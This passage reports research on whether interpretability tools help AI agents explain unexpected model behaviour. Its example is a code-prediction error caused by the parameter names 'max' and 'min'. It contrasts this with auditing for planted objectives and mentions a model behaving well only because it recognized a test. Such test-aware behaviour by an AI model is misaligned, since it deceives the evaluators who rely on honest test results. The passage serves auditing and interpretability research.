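Success in finding a planted objective may not carry over to finding ordinary faults. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model wrongly predicted what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. The cause was the names of two parameters. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

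The researchers then gave AI agents the original conversation and asked whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools made the agents' predictions more accurate for either of the two models the researchers tested. The result was the same with agents from three companies, including models much stronger than the one in AuditBench.

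Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted secret often shows up inside a model as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. But the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, and the agent needed to know that they had caused the error. The tools usually displayed the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. An automated check of one tool's output found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

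The agents could not edit the prompt, since that would have given them the answer. A developer could edit it, and renaming two parameters takes less time than reading descriptions of dozens of units. Internal features could be more valuable when editing the prompt cannot settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognized a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for such cases, though not a direct test of them.
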